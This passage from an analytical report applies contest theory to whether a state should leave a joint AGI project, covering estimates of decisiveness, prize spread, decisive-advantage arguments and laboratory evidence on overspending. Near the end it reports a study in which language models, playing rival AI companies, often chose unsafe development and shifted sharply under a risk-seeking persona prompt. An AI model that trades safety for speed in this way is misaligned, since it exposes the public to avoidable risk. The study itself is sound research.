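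Under the ratio form, the odds of winning are the ratio of the two efforts raised to the power r. Taking logarithms turns this into a straight line:

**log(odds) = r · log(x / y) + b.**

Here x and y are the two sides' efforts, and b is any advantage one side has when their efforts are equal. A researcher who knows the efforts and winners in many contests can fit this line, and its slope is r.

*Nonparametric Identification and Estimation of Contests with Uncertainty* (Shakhgildyan, 2023) applies a more flexible method to US House elections from 1972 to 2016. The method assumes that a candidate's chance of winning depends on the ratio of the two campaigns' spending, but estimates the shape of that relationship from the data. Incumbents won 93.9% of the contests and spent 2.5 times as much as challengers on average. Shakhgildyan estimates that they would have won 85% if they had spent the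 same as their challengers.

These averages imply a rough value for r. Winning 93.9% of the time means odds of about 15.4 to 1, and winning 85% means odds of 5.7 to 1. Spending 2.5 times as much therefore multiplied the odds by about 2.7, which corresponds to an r of about 1.1. (This is arithmetic on averages, not one of Shakhgildyan's estimates.)

A researcher who overlooked incumbents' other advantages, such as name recognition, would attribute the whole 15.4 to money and get an r of about 3. At that value, the weaker side in a race would net nothing, as in an all-pay auction. The same mistake is easy to make with AI. If American developers have both more chips and more experienced researchers than their Chinese rivals, attributing their entire lead to chips would make r look too high.

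Shakhgildyan also infers each candidate's cost of raising money from how much they spent, assuming that they spent the amount that served them best. In elections, this cost corresponds to the strength ratio, a.

Battles provide another large set of contests. Hwang (2009), in *Three Essays on Conflict and Cooperation*, built a formula that has the ratio and difference forms as limiting cases, then fitted it to battles from seventeenth-century Europe and the Second World War to see which form was more plausible. Counting soldiers is a crude way to measure effort. Hwang describes Trevor Dupuy's study of 81 engagements in 1943 and 1944, in which Dupuy concluded that German forces consistently fought more efficiently than Allied ones. Counting chips has the same weakness, because some researchers use chips better than others.

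### Problems with the estimates

Jia and colleagues point out that researchers can rarely observe effort directly. Studies of war use casualties or troop numbers instead, but these leave out morale, intelligence and logistics. Random errors in measuring effort usually make estimates of r too low, because they weaken the measured link between effort and winning.

Earlier results can also change how hard contestants try. In professional basketball, a team that has secured first place may try less hard, and coaches rest their best players once a game is decided. In a study of professional basketball games, Jia therefore excluded all games after 31 March and any in which one team led by at least 20 points after three quarters.

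In AI, success probably increases effort. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that improvements in AI attract more investment. If a developer has a large budget partly because it is ahead, a simple comparison of budgets and results will overstate r.

The usual remedy is to find something that changes effort but has no other effect on who wins. Studies of conflict have used rainfall. For AI, an analyst might use a local power shortage that delayed one developer's data center.

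Litigants tend to settle lopsided disputes, so the cases that reach trial are unusually close, and legal spending can look less effective than it is. Similarly, a state that expected to lose badly would not leave a joint project.

Even good data may not identify the right formula. Jia and colleagues report that the ratio form, the logistic difference form and a version with normally distributed luck are almost impossible to tell apart in practice. One survey they cite concluded that a reliable test would need an unrealistic amount of data. Formulas that fit past contests equally well can give different predictions for much larger budgets, and an AGI race would probably involve budgets larger than any in the data.

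### Why a single race is not enough

Any estimate needs some variety in the results. The Ford condition, described by Jia and colleagues, requires that however a researcher divides the contestants into two groups, at least one member of each group has beaten a member of the other. If one group always wins, the estimate of its advantage grows without limit.

A single AGI race would fail this test because its result would provide almost no information about r. The best-fitting r would be infinite if the side with more effort won, since a higher r always makes that result more likely, and zero if the side with less effort won.

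Budgets alone are not enough to estimate both decisiveness, r, and prize spread, D. Two equal rivals in a Tullock contest each spend r·D/4, so budgets of 20 are consistent with r = 1 and D = 80, but also with r = 2 and D = 40. If winning is worth 90, leaving is worth 30 in the first case and 50 in the second. A state whose share of the joint project is worth 40 should therefore stay in the first case and leave in the second, although an observer would see the same spending in both. Gan's figure for how strongly speed affects the outcome has this limitation, since it was chosen to match an assumed level of spending.

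Abraham and colleagues keep decisiveness and prize spread separate in their model of two countries that choose between careful and accelerated development. If one country accelerates and the other is careful, the careful one finishes first with probability x. The first to finish gets A and the second gets B. A country with a careful rival therefore gains (0.5 − x)·(A − B) by accelerating, and it does so if this exceeds its loss from the extra risk, which both countries share. If accelerating means doubling effort, x is 1/3 at r = 1 and 1/5 at r = 2. A country's decision to accelerate shows only that the product is large enough, which could be due to either factor.

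### Evidence on decisiveness in AI

Competition between AI developers to release the best model is the closest substitute for repeated AGI races. It is imperfect because each model builds on earlier ones, several developers compete at once, and they keep much of their effort secret.

Rendall and colleagues describe how, for at least a decade, developers have turned more data and computing power into steadily better performance. This predictability is a reason to expect a fairly high r.

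Dung cites an argument by Miles Brundage and Grace Werner that diminishing returns to computing power and data make it harder to advance the frontier than to catch up. Such diminishing returns lower r only if each *doubling* of computing power starts to add less capability. Dung acknowledges that better algorithms could offset such a slowdown.

Total spending is a poor predictor of who leads. Amazon, Microsoft and Meta have invested on a scale similar to Google's, yet OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent much of their computing power, have more often had the strongest public model. But cloud companies build many of their data centers to serve customers, so their total investment is weak evidence about r. To estimate r, an analyst needs to know how much computing power each developer uses for research, and companies rarely publish that figure.

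OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have each had the strongest public model at some point since 2023, but this doesn't show that luck matters a lot (a low r). If two developers make similar efforts, each should lead about half the time whatever r is. To learn much about r, we need contests between developers whose efforts differ.

The best Chinese models have generally trailed the best American ones by some months. Whether that makes the race close depends on how much the gap varies as well as on its average size. Suppose a developer finishes six months behind its rival on average. If the gap has a standard deviation of about three months, the developer will finish first only 2% of the time, assuming a normal distribution. If the standard deviation is about twelve months, it will finish first 31% of the time.

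Today's gap also reflects how hard each country is trying. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). If China tried harder after a joint project broke up, the gap could shrink even if r stayed the same.

Copying helps the side that is behind. Dung notes that a developer can train its own model on a rival model's answers, a technique called distillation, or steal the rival's model. In 2025, AI companies were generally thought to be at security level two or three out of five, where level five means being able to withstand a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. Copying before anyone reaches AGI lowers r, as other kinds of shared knowledge do.

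None of this settles the value of r. An analyst can ask forecasters how likely a program with twice its rival's effort would be to win, then convert their answers:

| Chance for the program with twice the effort | Implied r |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6 |
| 67% | 1 |
| 75% | 1.6 |
| 80% | 2 |
| 90% | 3.2 |

A range of 0.5 to 2 for r seems reasonable for a first calculation. The simplest model of research as a search for ideas gives an r of 1, and values above 2 give the same payoffs as 2.

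### Two meanings of "winner-take-all"

People who call the AGI race "winner-take-all" may mean that the stronger program will almost certainly win, which is a claim about r. They may also mean that the winner will get nearly everything, which is a claim about D.

Suppose a state has an equal rival and a share of the joint project worth 40. If the winner gets 55, the loser gets 45 and decisiveness, r, is 1, leaving is worth 47.5, so the state should leave. An adviser then warns that the race is winner-take-all. If this means that r is 2 or more, leaving is worth 45 and the state should still leave. If it means that the winner gets 100 and the loser nothing, with r still at 1, leaving is worth 25 and the state should stay.

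### Would a lead of months be decisive?

The main argument for a very large D is that AI could speed up its own development. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in a 2024 essay quoted by Dung that superintelligence "will give a decisive economic and military advantage".

Dung sets out the reasoning behind this view before criticising it. Once AI can do AI research, it can help build a better system, which does the research even faster. The resulting systems could do most kinds of work and speed up technological progress in general. The state that controlled them could turn its economic and technological lead into military power.

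In this scenario, a short lead in time produces a large technological advantage. Rendall and colleagues cite William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who think a century of technological progress in a decade is likely if AI development continues without an agreed slowdown. A six-month lead would equal five years of ordinary progress at ten times the normal pace, and fifty years at a hundred times.

Some analysts fear that the leader could use this technology to find and destroy a rival's nuclear submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build an impenetrable missile defence. The loser could then no longer deter an attack, and its payoff, L, might be far below its current payoff.

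James Fearon, whose theory of bargaining and war underlies the exit condition, argues against this in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND volume. A state whose nuclear weapons can survive a first attack can retaliate even if it is losing a conventional war. North Korea has 7% of the population of the US and a tiny economy, yet its weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon concludes that even massive economic growth from AGI would not let a country safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

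To escape this problem, the winner would have to destroy all of the rival's nuclear weapons at once or block nearly all of them in flight. Fearon doubts that AGI could make either reliable. An attack would involve thousands of uncertain steps that nobody could test together in advance, and the defender could add decoys or hide weapons in new places. For example, a plan with 1,000 independent steps, each 99.9% reliable, would succeed only 37% of the time.

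Fearon also expects deployment to be slow. An AI system might design an excellent drone swarm, but people would still have to build factories and reorganise military units, and they would disagree about how to do it. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) makes a related argument about the economy, describing AI competition as a marathon to spread the technology widely that doesn't end when someone builds AGI. If so, a country that came second in building AGI could still do well if it adopted the technology effectively.

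Dung doubts that a small lead would be enough. A state might dominate rivals that had today's AI, but not rivals whose systems were only slightly behind. A rival could catch up by stealing the leader's model, or slow the leader down by sabotaging or even bombing its data centers. Dung adds that a very rapid acceleration would increase the danger of losing control of AI, in which case no state would hold the advantage.

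Rendall and colleagues, including Dung and Dung's coauthor, give a reason not to rely too heavily on Fearon's limits. Fearon asks how anyone can usefully define a superintelligence we cannot yet conceive of, and they reply that something hard to conceive of is not necessarily improbable. They compare people guessing whether superintelligence could defeat a nuclear deterrent to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them.

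The arguments against a decisive advantage seem strong for a lead of a few months at roughly today's pace of progress. They are weaker if AI speeds up progress a hundredfold, because defenders might not have time to respond. Fearon's argument also applies only to states whose nuclear weapons can survive an attack. Of the nine founders in the 2026 Intelsat plan, only the US and the UK have nuclear weapons, so an analyst should probably use a lower L for Germany or Japan. A state that is safe from invasion could still lose most of the economic prize.

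An analyst can turn this dispute into a probability. Suppose that a decisive advantage would give the winner 150 and the loser −50, while an ordinary lead would give them 60 and 40. If both sides choose their budgets before they know which it will be, the analyst can use the average payoffs. With r = 1 and a share worth 40, a state should respond as follows:

| Strength ratio (a) | When the state should leave |
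|---|---|
| 1 | If the chance of a decisive advantage is below 11% |
| 1.5 | If it is below 29% |
| 2 | If it is below 89% |
| 4 | Whatever the chance |

So a state with an equal rival should stay even if it thinks a decisive advantage is fairly unlikely.

The value of leaving also depends on what the rival believes about the prize. In the RAND volume, Karl Mueller stresses that leaders act on what they expect AGI to do, whether or not they are right. Suppose the winner would get 70 and the loser 30, so D is 40. With equal rivals and r = 1, leaving is worth 40. If the rival mistakenly believes that D is 80, and the leaver knows this, the rival spends more and the value of leaving falls to 34.4. An analyst who thinks the prize is exaggerated should therefore use a smaller D for the leaver, but may still need a large D to predict the rival's spending.

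### Finding the input that matters most

With so much uncertainty, a single best guess for each input can give false confidence. A better procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a plausible range for each input, and write down the reason for it before calculating the result.
2. Calculate the values of leaving and staying with a central estimate of every input.
3. Move one input at a time across its range, and find the value at which the advice changes.
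4. Move inputs together if they have a common cause. AI that speeds up its own development would increase D, for instance, and might also change r.
5. Report which input moves the result most, along with the value at which it reverses the advice.

For example, leaving is worth 38.8 to a state with a = 1.5, r = 1, W = 90, L = 10 and a share worth 40, so the state should stay, but by a margin of only 1.2. The next table shows how these values change as each input varies, with W + L held at 100.

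| Input | Range | Leaving minus staying at the low end | At the high end | Advice changes at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength ratio (a) | 1 to 3 | −10.0 | +15.0 | 1.58 |
| Value of the share (s·J) | 32 to 48 | +6.8 | −9.2 | 38.8 |
| Prize spread (D) | 20 to 100 | +7.2 | −4.0 | 71 |
| Decisiveness (r) | 0.5 to 2 | +4.1 | −3.3 | 0.88 |

The most extreme result can occur between the ends of a range, so the analyst should check values there too. For r, the worst result for leaving is −5.9, near r = 1.5.

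Relative strength matters most in this example, with a swing of 25 points. If a is 3, leaving is worth more than 50 at every r and D in these ranges, so the state should leave even if its share is worth 48. If a is 1 and the share is worth 40, the state should leave only if r times D is less than 40.

The ranking depends on the ranges. The range for a is wide because, as Rendall and colleagues point out, AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and tests of its capabilities are imprecise. If better intelligence narrowed a to between 1.4 and 1.6, its swing would fall to about 3 points, and the value of the share would matter most. The analyst would then need to find out what the joint project is worth, because another month refining the estimate of the rival's strength would probably be wasted.

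## How people in experiments depart from the predictions

The net contest payoff, u, is calculated on the assumption that each side spends the amount that is best for itself. In laboratory contests for real but small prizes, most people spend more than that. Many also fight over a prize when accepting a share of it would have given them a larger payoff.

### How much people overspend

Most of the evidence comes from Tullock contests with r = 1, which work like a raffle. In the earliest of these experiments, from 1989, pairs of people competed for $8. In equilibrium each would spend $2, but on average they spent significantly more.

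*Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments* (Sheremeta, 2013) compares 30 contest experiments and finds significant overspending in 28 of them. The median result is 72% above equilibrium, and the significant results range from 10% to 256% above it. In some experiments, people lost money on average.

The median is probably too high for a race between two sides, because overspending increases with the number of contestants. Sheremeta's regression predicts overspending of 22% for two players who each start with as much money as the prize is worth and change opponents every round. In one experiment that varied the number of players, overspending was 30% with two, 61% with four and 230% with nine.

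People also overspend less when they have little to spend. In the two experiments without significant overspending, players could spend at most 24 for a prize worth 32 and at most 20 for a prize worth 72. *Overbidding and heterogeneous behavior in contest experiments* (Chowdhury and Marini, 2024) reports that across the same 30 experiments, overspending first rises and then falls as players have more money available. An AGI prize could be worth many times what a government can put into a race, so a budget limit might prevent some overspending.

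Sheremeta also reports significant overspending in all-pay auctions, citing a longer survey written with Dechenaux and Kovenock. Equal rivals in an all-pay auction already spend the whole prize spread, D, between them in equilibrium. If both spent 30% more than their equilibrium amounts in the running example, leaving would be worth −2, which is worse than losing without spending anything.

### Mistakes, enjoyment and rivalry

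One explanation is that people make mistakes. A confused player who picks a budget at random will spend half the maximum on average, so a higher maximum should lead to more spending. Sheremeta tested this with groups of four competing for a prize of 120, where the equilibrium budget was 22.5. Players who could spend up to 60 spent 29.3 on average, and those who could spend up to 40 spent 21.0. This fits the explanation, although the players with the higher maximum also had more money and may have minded losing it less.

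People may also enjoy winning. In another experiment, Sheremeta offered players a final contest with a prize of zero, and more than 40% still paid to compete. Those who spent more in this contest also tended to spend more when the prize had value.

A third explanation is rivalry, where players care about doing better than their opponents as well as about their own earnings.

The value of leaving depends on which explanation is right. Suppose two equal rivals with r = 1 each spend 30 in the running example, 50% more than the equilibrium budget of 20. If the extra spending is a mistake, leaving is worth 10 + 40 − 30 = 20. If instead each government values victory itself at 40, on top of the material prize, then D is 120, the equilibrium budget is 30, and leaving is worth 40 by the government's own values, the same as staying. The country's material payoff is still 20, so an analyst has to decide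 whether to count a leader's enjoyment of winning.

### What overspending does to the value of leaving

If both sides exceed their equilibrium budgets by the same fraction, k, their costs rise but their odds stay the same. In a Tullock contest with stable budgets, u falls by k·r·p·(1 − p). For equal rivals at r = 1, overspending by 50% cuts u from 0.25 to 0.125.

The table shows what leaving is worth in the running example with r = 1, if we count the excess as a mistake. Staying is worth 40.

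| Strength ratio (a) | No overspending | 22% | 50% | 72% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 61 | 58 | 55 | 52 |
| 2 | 46 | 42 | 37 | 33 |
| 1 | 30 | 26 | 20 | 16 |
| 1/2 | 19 | 15 | 10 | 6 |
| Ratio above which leaving pays | 1.58 | 1.87 | 2.26 | 2.58 |

A state with twice its rival's strength should therefore leave if both sides overspend by 22%, but stay if they overspend by 50%.

Good advice within the leaver's own government recovers only a small part of the value lost to overspending. Leaving is worth 30 if neither the leaver nor an equal rival overspends, and 20 if both overspend by 50%. If only the rival overspends and the leaver chooses its best response, the leaver spends 19 and wins 39% of the time, which makes leaving worth 22.

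### Choosing between a fixed division and a contest

The experiment closest to the exit decision is in Herbst, Konrad and Morath's *Balance of power and the propensity of conflict* (2015). Pairs of students in Munich saw a proposed division of 549 points, worth about €11. If both accepted, they split the points as proposed. If both refused, they fought a Tullock contest with r = 1 for the whole amount. If only one refused, they fought nine times out of ten. Each student played 30 rounds with changing partners.

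The stronger player paid less for each unit of effort. The two players' costs per unit were either 4 and 5, a strength ratio of 1.25, or 2 and 7, a ratio of 3.5. In each pair of numbers below, the stronger player comes first.

| Strength ratio | Points offered | Predicted payoff from fighting | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 305 and 244 | 169 and 108 | 9% and 30% |
| 1.25 | 275 and 274 | 169 and 108 | 35% and 8% |
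| 1.25 | 427 and 122 | 169 and 108 | 3% and 62% |
| 3.5 | 427 and 122 | 332 and 27 | 9% and 33% |
| 3.5 | 305 and 244 | 332 and 27 | 45% and 8% |

(In the equal division, a random draw decided who got the extra point.)

The theory predicts a refusal in only one case, when the stronger player has a ratio of 3.5 and is offered 305, because fighting should be worth 332 to that player. A fixed share creates this problem when one member pulls ahead. In the experiment, only 45% of these offers led to a refusal. Caution may explain part of this. When players with the same advantage fought in another version of the experiment, they earned 318.5 on average, not much more than 305.

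In the other cases, refusing costs both players money, yet people often refused. When the division matched the players' strengths, about a third of pairs ended up fighting, usually because the weaker player refused. This was true whether the strengths were similar or very different. Herbst and colleagues suggest that some people care about their relative standing, since a weaker player is certain to finish behind by accepting but might finish ahead by fighting.

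The same motive could explain why stronger players so often refused an equal division, even though it was worth about 105 points more to them than fighting. Stronger players with a ratio of 3.5 stood to gain slightly less by accepting 427 points, but they refused only 9% of the time.

When pairs that were offered a matching division did fight, they spent 17% more than predicted if their strengths were similar and 48% more if their strengths were very different.

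In another version, each player named the share they wanted, and they fought if the two demands added up to more than 549. Similar players fought 27% of the time and very unequal ones 53%. Suggesting a division only reduced the rate for unequal pairs to 51%. A treaty that leaves shares open to renegotiation could therefore be risky if one member has pulled far ahead, although a fixed share can also lead that member to leave.

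### Joining an alliance or standing alone

*Endogenous group formation in experimental contests*, by Herbst, Konrad and Morath (2013), tests the earlier case in which two allies facing an outsider may free-ride on each other. Three players competed for 450 tokens, worth €10. Two of them voted on whether to form an alliance against the third. If they disagreed, a random draw decided.

The theory predicts that the two voters do equally well in an alliance or alone. The experimenters therefore attached a fee of 5 tokens to one of the options, so anyone who cared only about money should have voted for the other. But 49% of votes were for an alliance even when the alliance carried the fee, and only 63% were when standing alone carried it. Players who spent heavily in three-way contests were less likely to vote for an alliance, probably because they expected their ally to rely on them. The member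 most eager to win may therefore be the most likely to leave a joint project.

Allies free-rode less than the theory predicts. The theory predicted that each ally would spend 25 tokens, but allies spent 52 on average when the experimenters imposed the alliance and 63 when it followed a vote. The outsider was predicted to win two-thirds of the time but won only a little over half. A state that leaves because it expects the others to free-ride could therefore badly overestimate its chance of winning.

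Allies put in more effort when a vote formed the alliance, but the outsider also spent more. The allies' chance of winning therefore stayed at about 48%, and each ally's average payoff fell from 47 tokens to 40.

Deck, Foster and Song (2012), in *Alliances in Defense against an Opportunistic Opponent*, also found that allies did better than expected. As the theory predicted, two defenders earned more by protecting themselves together than by competing to avoid being the weaker target. But their alliances also made a successful attack less likely, when the theory predicted they would make it more likely.

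### People in a simulated AI race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play rival AI companies. The analysis covers 338 people, recruited online and matched in pairs. In each round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and had a higher immediate payoff. After the fifth round, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone further won a prize worth £2.

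A winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The risk was proportional to the fraction of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. People chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. The planned comparison between 60% and 90% showed no significant difference, and a separate test of people's willingness to take risks did not predict their choices.

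An evolutionary model of the same game, in which successful strategies spread through a population, predicts a much sharper response to danger than people show. At its reference settings, players choose Unsafe 99%, 98% and 2% of the time as the danger rises. The model fits people's behavior better when it includes more random variation.

People seemed to respond more to their opponents than to the level of risk. A player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about twice as high if the opponent had just chosen it. The evidence for the effect of falling behind is weaker. In the most detailed analysis, each extra step of lead reduced the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter after both players had chosen Safe. This result was barely significant, and only with an adjustment for players' first choices. If the player had just chosen Unsafe and the opponent Safe, the estimated effect of a larger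 lead was a slight increase in the odds.

All of these findings about opponents and race position came from analyses the researchers had not planned. The setback hurt only the winner, so the experiment does not show how people would treat a catastrophe that hits everyone. It does suggest that after a departure, one program's decision to drop a precaution could lead its rival to do the same. An analyst estimating q₁, the risk of catastrophe in a race, shouldn't assume that greater danger will make the rivals much more careful.

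### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared 340 of the human players with seven language models in the two-player game. In the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The rate was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, 54% for GPT-5.4-nano, and between 73% and 83% for the three Gemini models.

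Even a model whose average was similar to people's could play differently. When the researchers grouped games by their sequence of moves, they found eleven common patterns. Human games fell into all eleven, but all of Claude Opus 5's games fell into two. The opponent's last move best predicted what people did next, while GPT-5-nano's position in the race best predicted its next move.

Telling a model to play a risk-seeking executive instead of a very cautious one raised its rate of Unsafe choices by 51 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model.

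The researchers checked whether one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, understood the game. The model answered 97% of questions about the rules correctly, but only 22% of questions about how a move would change the state of the race. They did not run this check on the seven models in the main comparison, so those models' choices may not reflect deliberate strategy. An analyst who uses language models to simulate governments could get a different forecast by changing the model or a sentence in the prompt.

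### Can students stand in for governments?

These experiments are limited evidence about states. The prizes were worth a few dollars or euros, and most subjects in the Munich experiments were students. A government could pay experts to calculate its best budget. It would also have to deal with legislatures, allies and its own reputation, which these experiments leave out.

Practice also reduced some mistakes. Weaker players in the division experiment refused about a third of offers overall but only about 20% in later rounds. The Tullock paradox, the low spending on lobbying mentioned earlier, suggests that people do not always overspend in real contests.

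A government would leave a joint AGI project once, with no practice rounds. Experts can correct its calculations but may not change its leader's desire to win. Herbst and colleagues suggest that leaders might care about relative standing because they face re-election or other domestic competition.

Deciding in groups may not help either. In *Do groups fight more?*, Ke, Morath and Seelos (2023) found that people chose conflict more often when they would fight as part of a group than when they would fight alone, even though the expected monetary gain from fighting was the same.

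The experiments are probably a better guide to the direction of an effect on governments than to its size. Sheremeta (2018) reports in *Experimental Research on Contests* that most predictions about direction hold in the laboratory, even though participants overspend. For example, larger prizes increase effort, and differences in ability reduce it. Nobody has shown that governments would overspend by the same percentage as the students in these experiments.

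An analyst should therefore start with equilibrium budgets, then repeat the calculation with both sides spending 20% to 30% more. If that reverses the advice, the case for leaving is weak. For a two-sided race, overspending of 72% is better treated as a stress test, but it is more plausible if leaving would create several competing programs. If a legislature or a chip shortage limits the budgets, the analyst should apply those limits instead of a percentage from experiments.

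Predicting what other members will do needs a different adjustment, because people do not switch from staying to leaving exactly when the exit condition is met. In the division experiment, participants refused an offer 62% of the time when it was worth only 14 points more than fighting, and 8% of the time when it was worth 166 points more. To keep its members, a project should offer each of them a share well above what the formula requires, and check whether the stronger members would resent being treated as equals.
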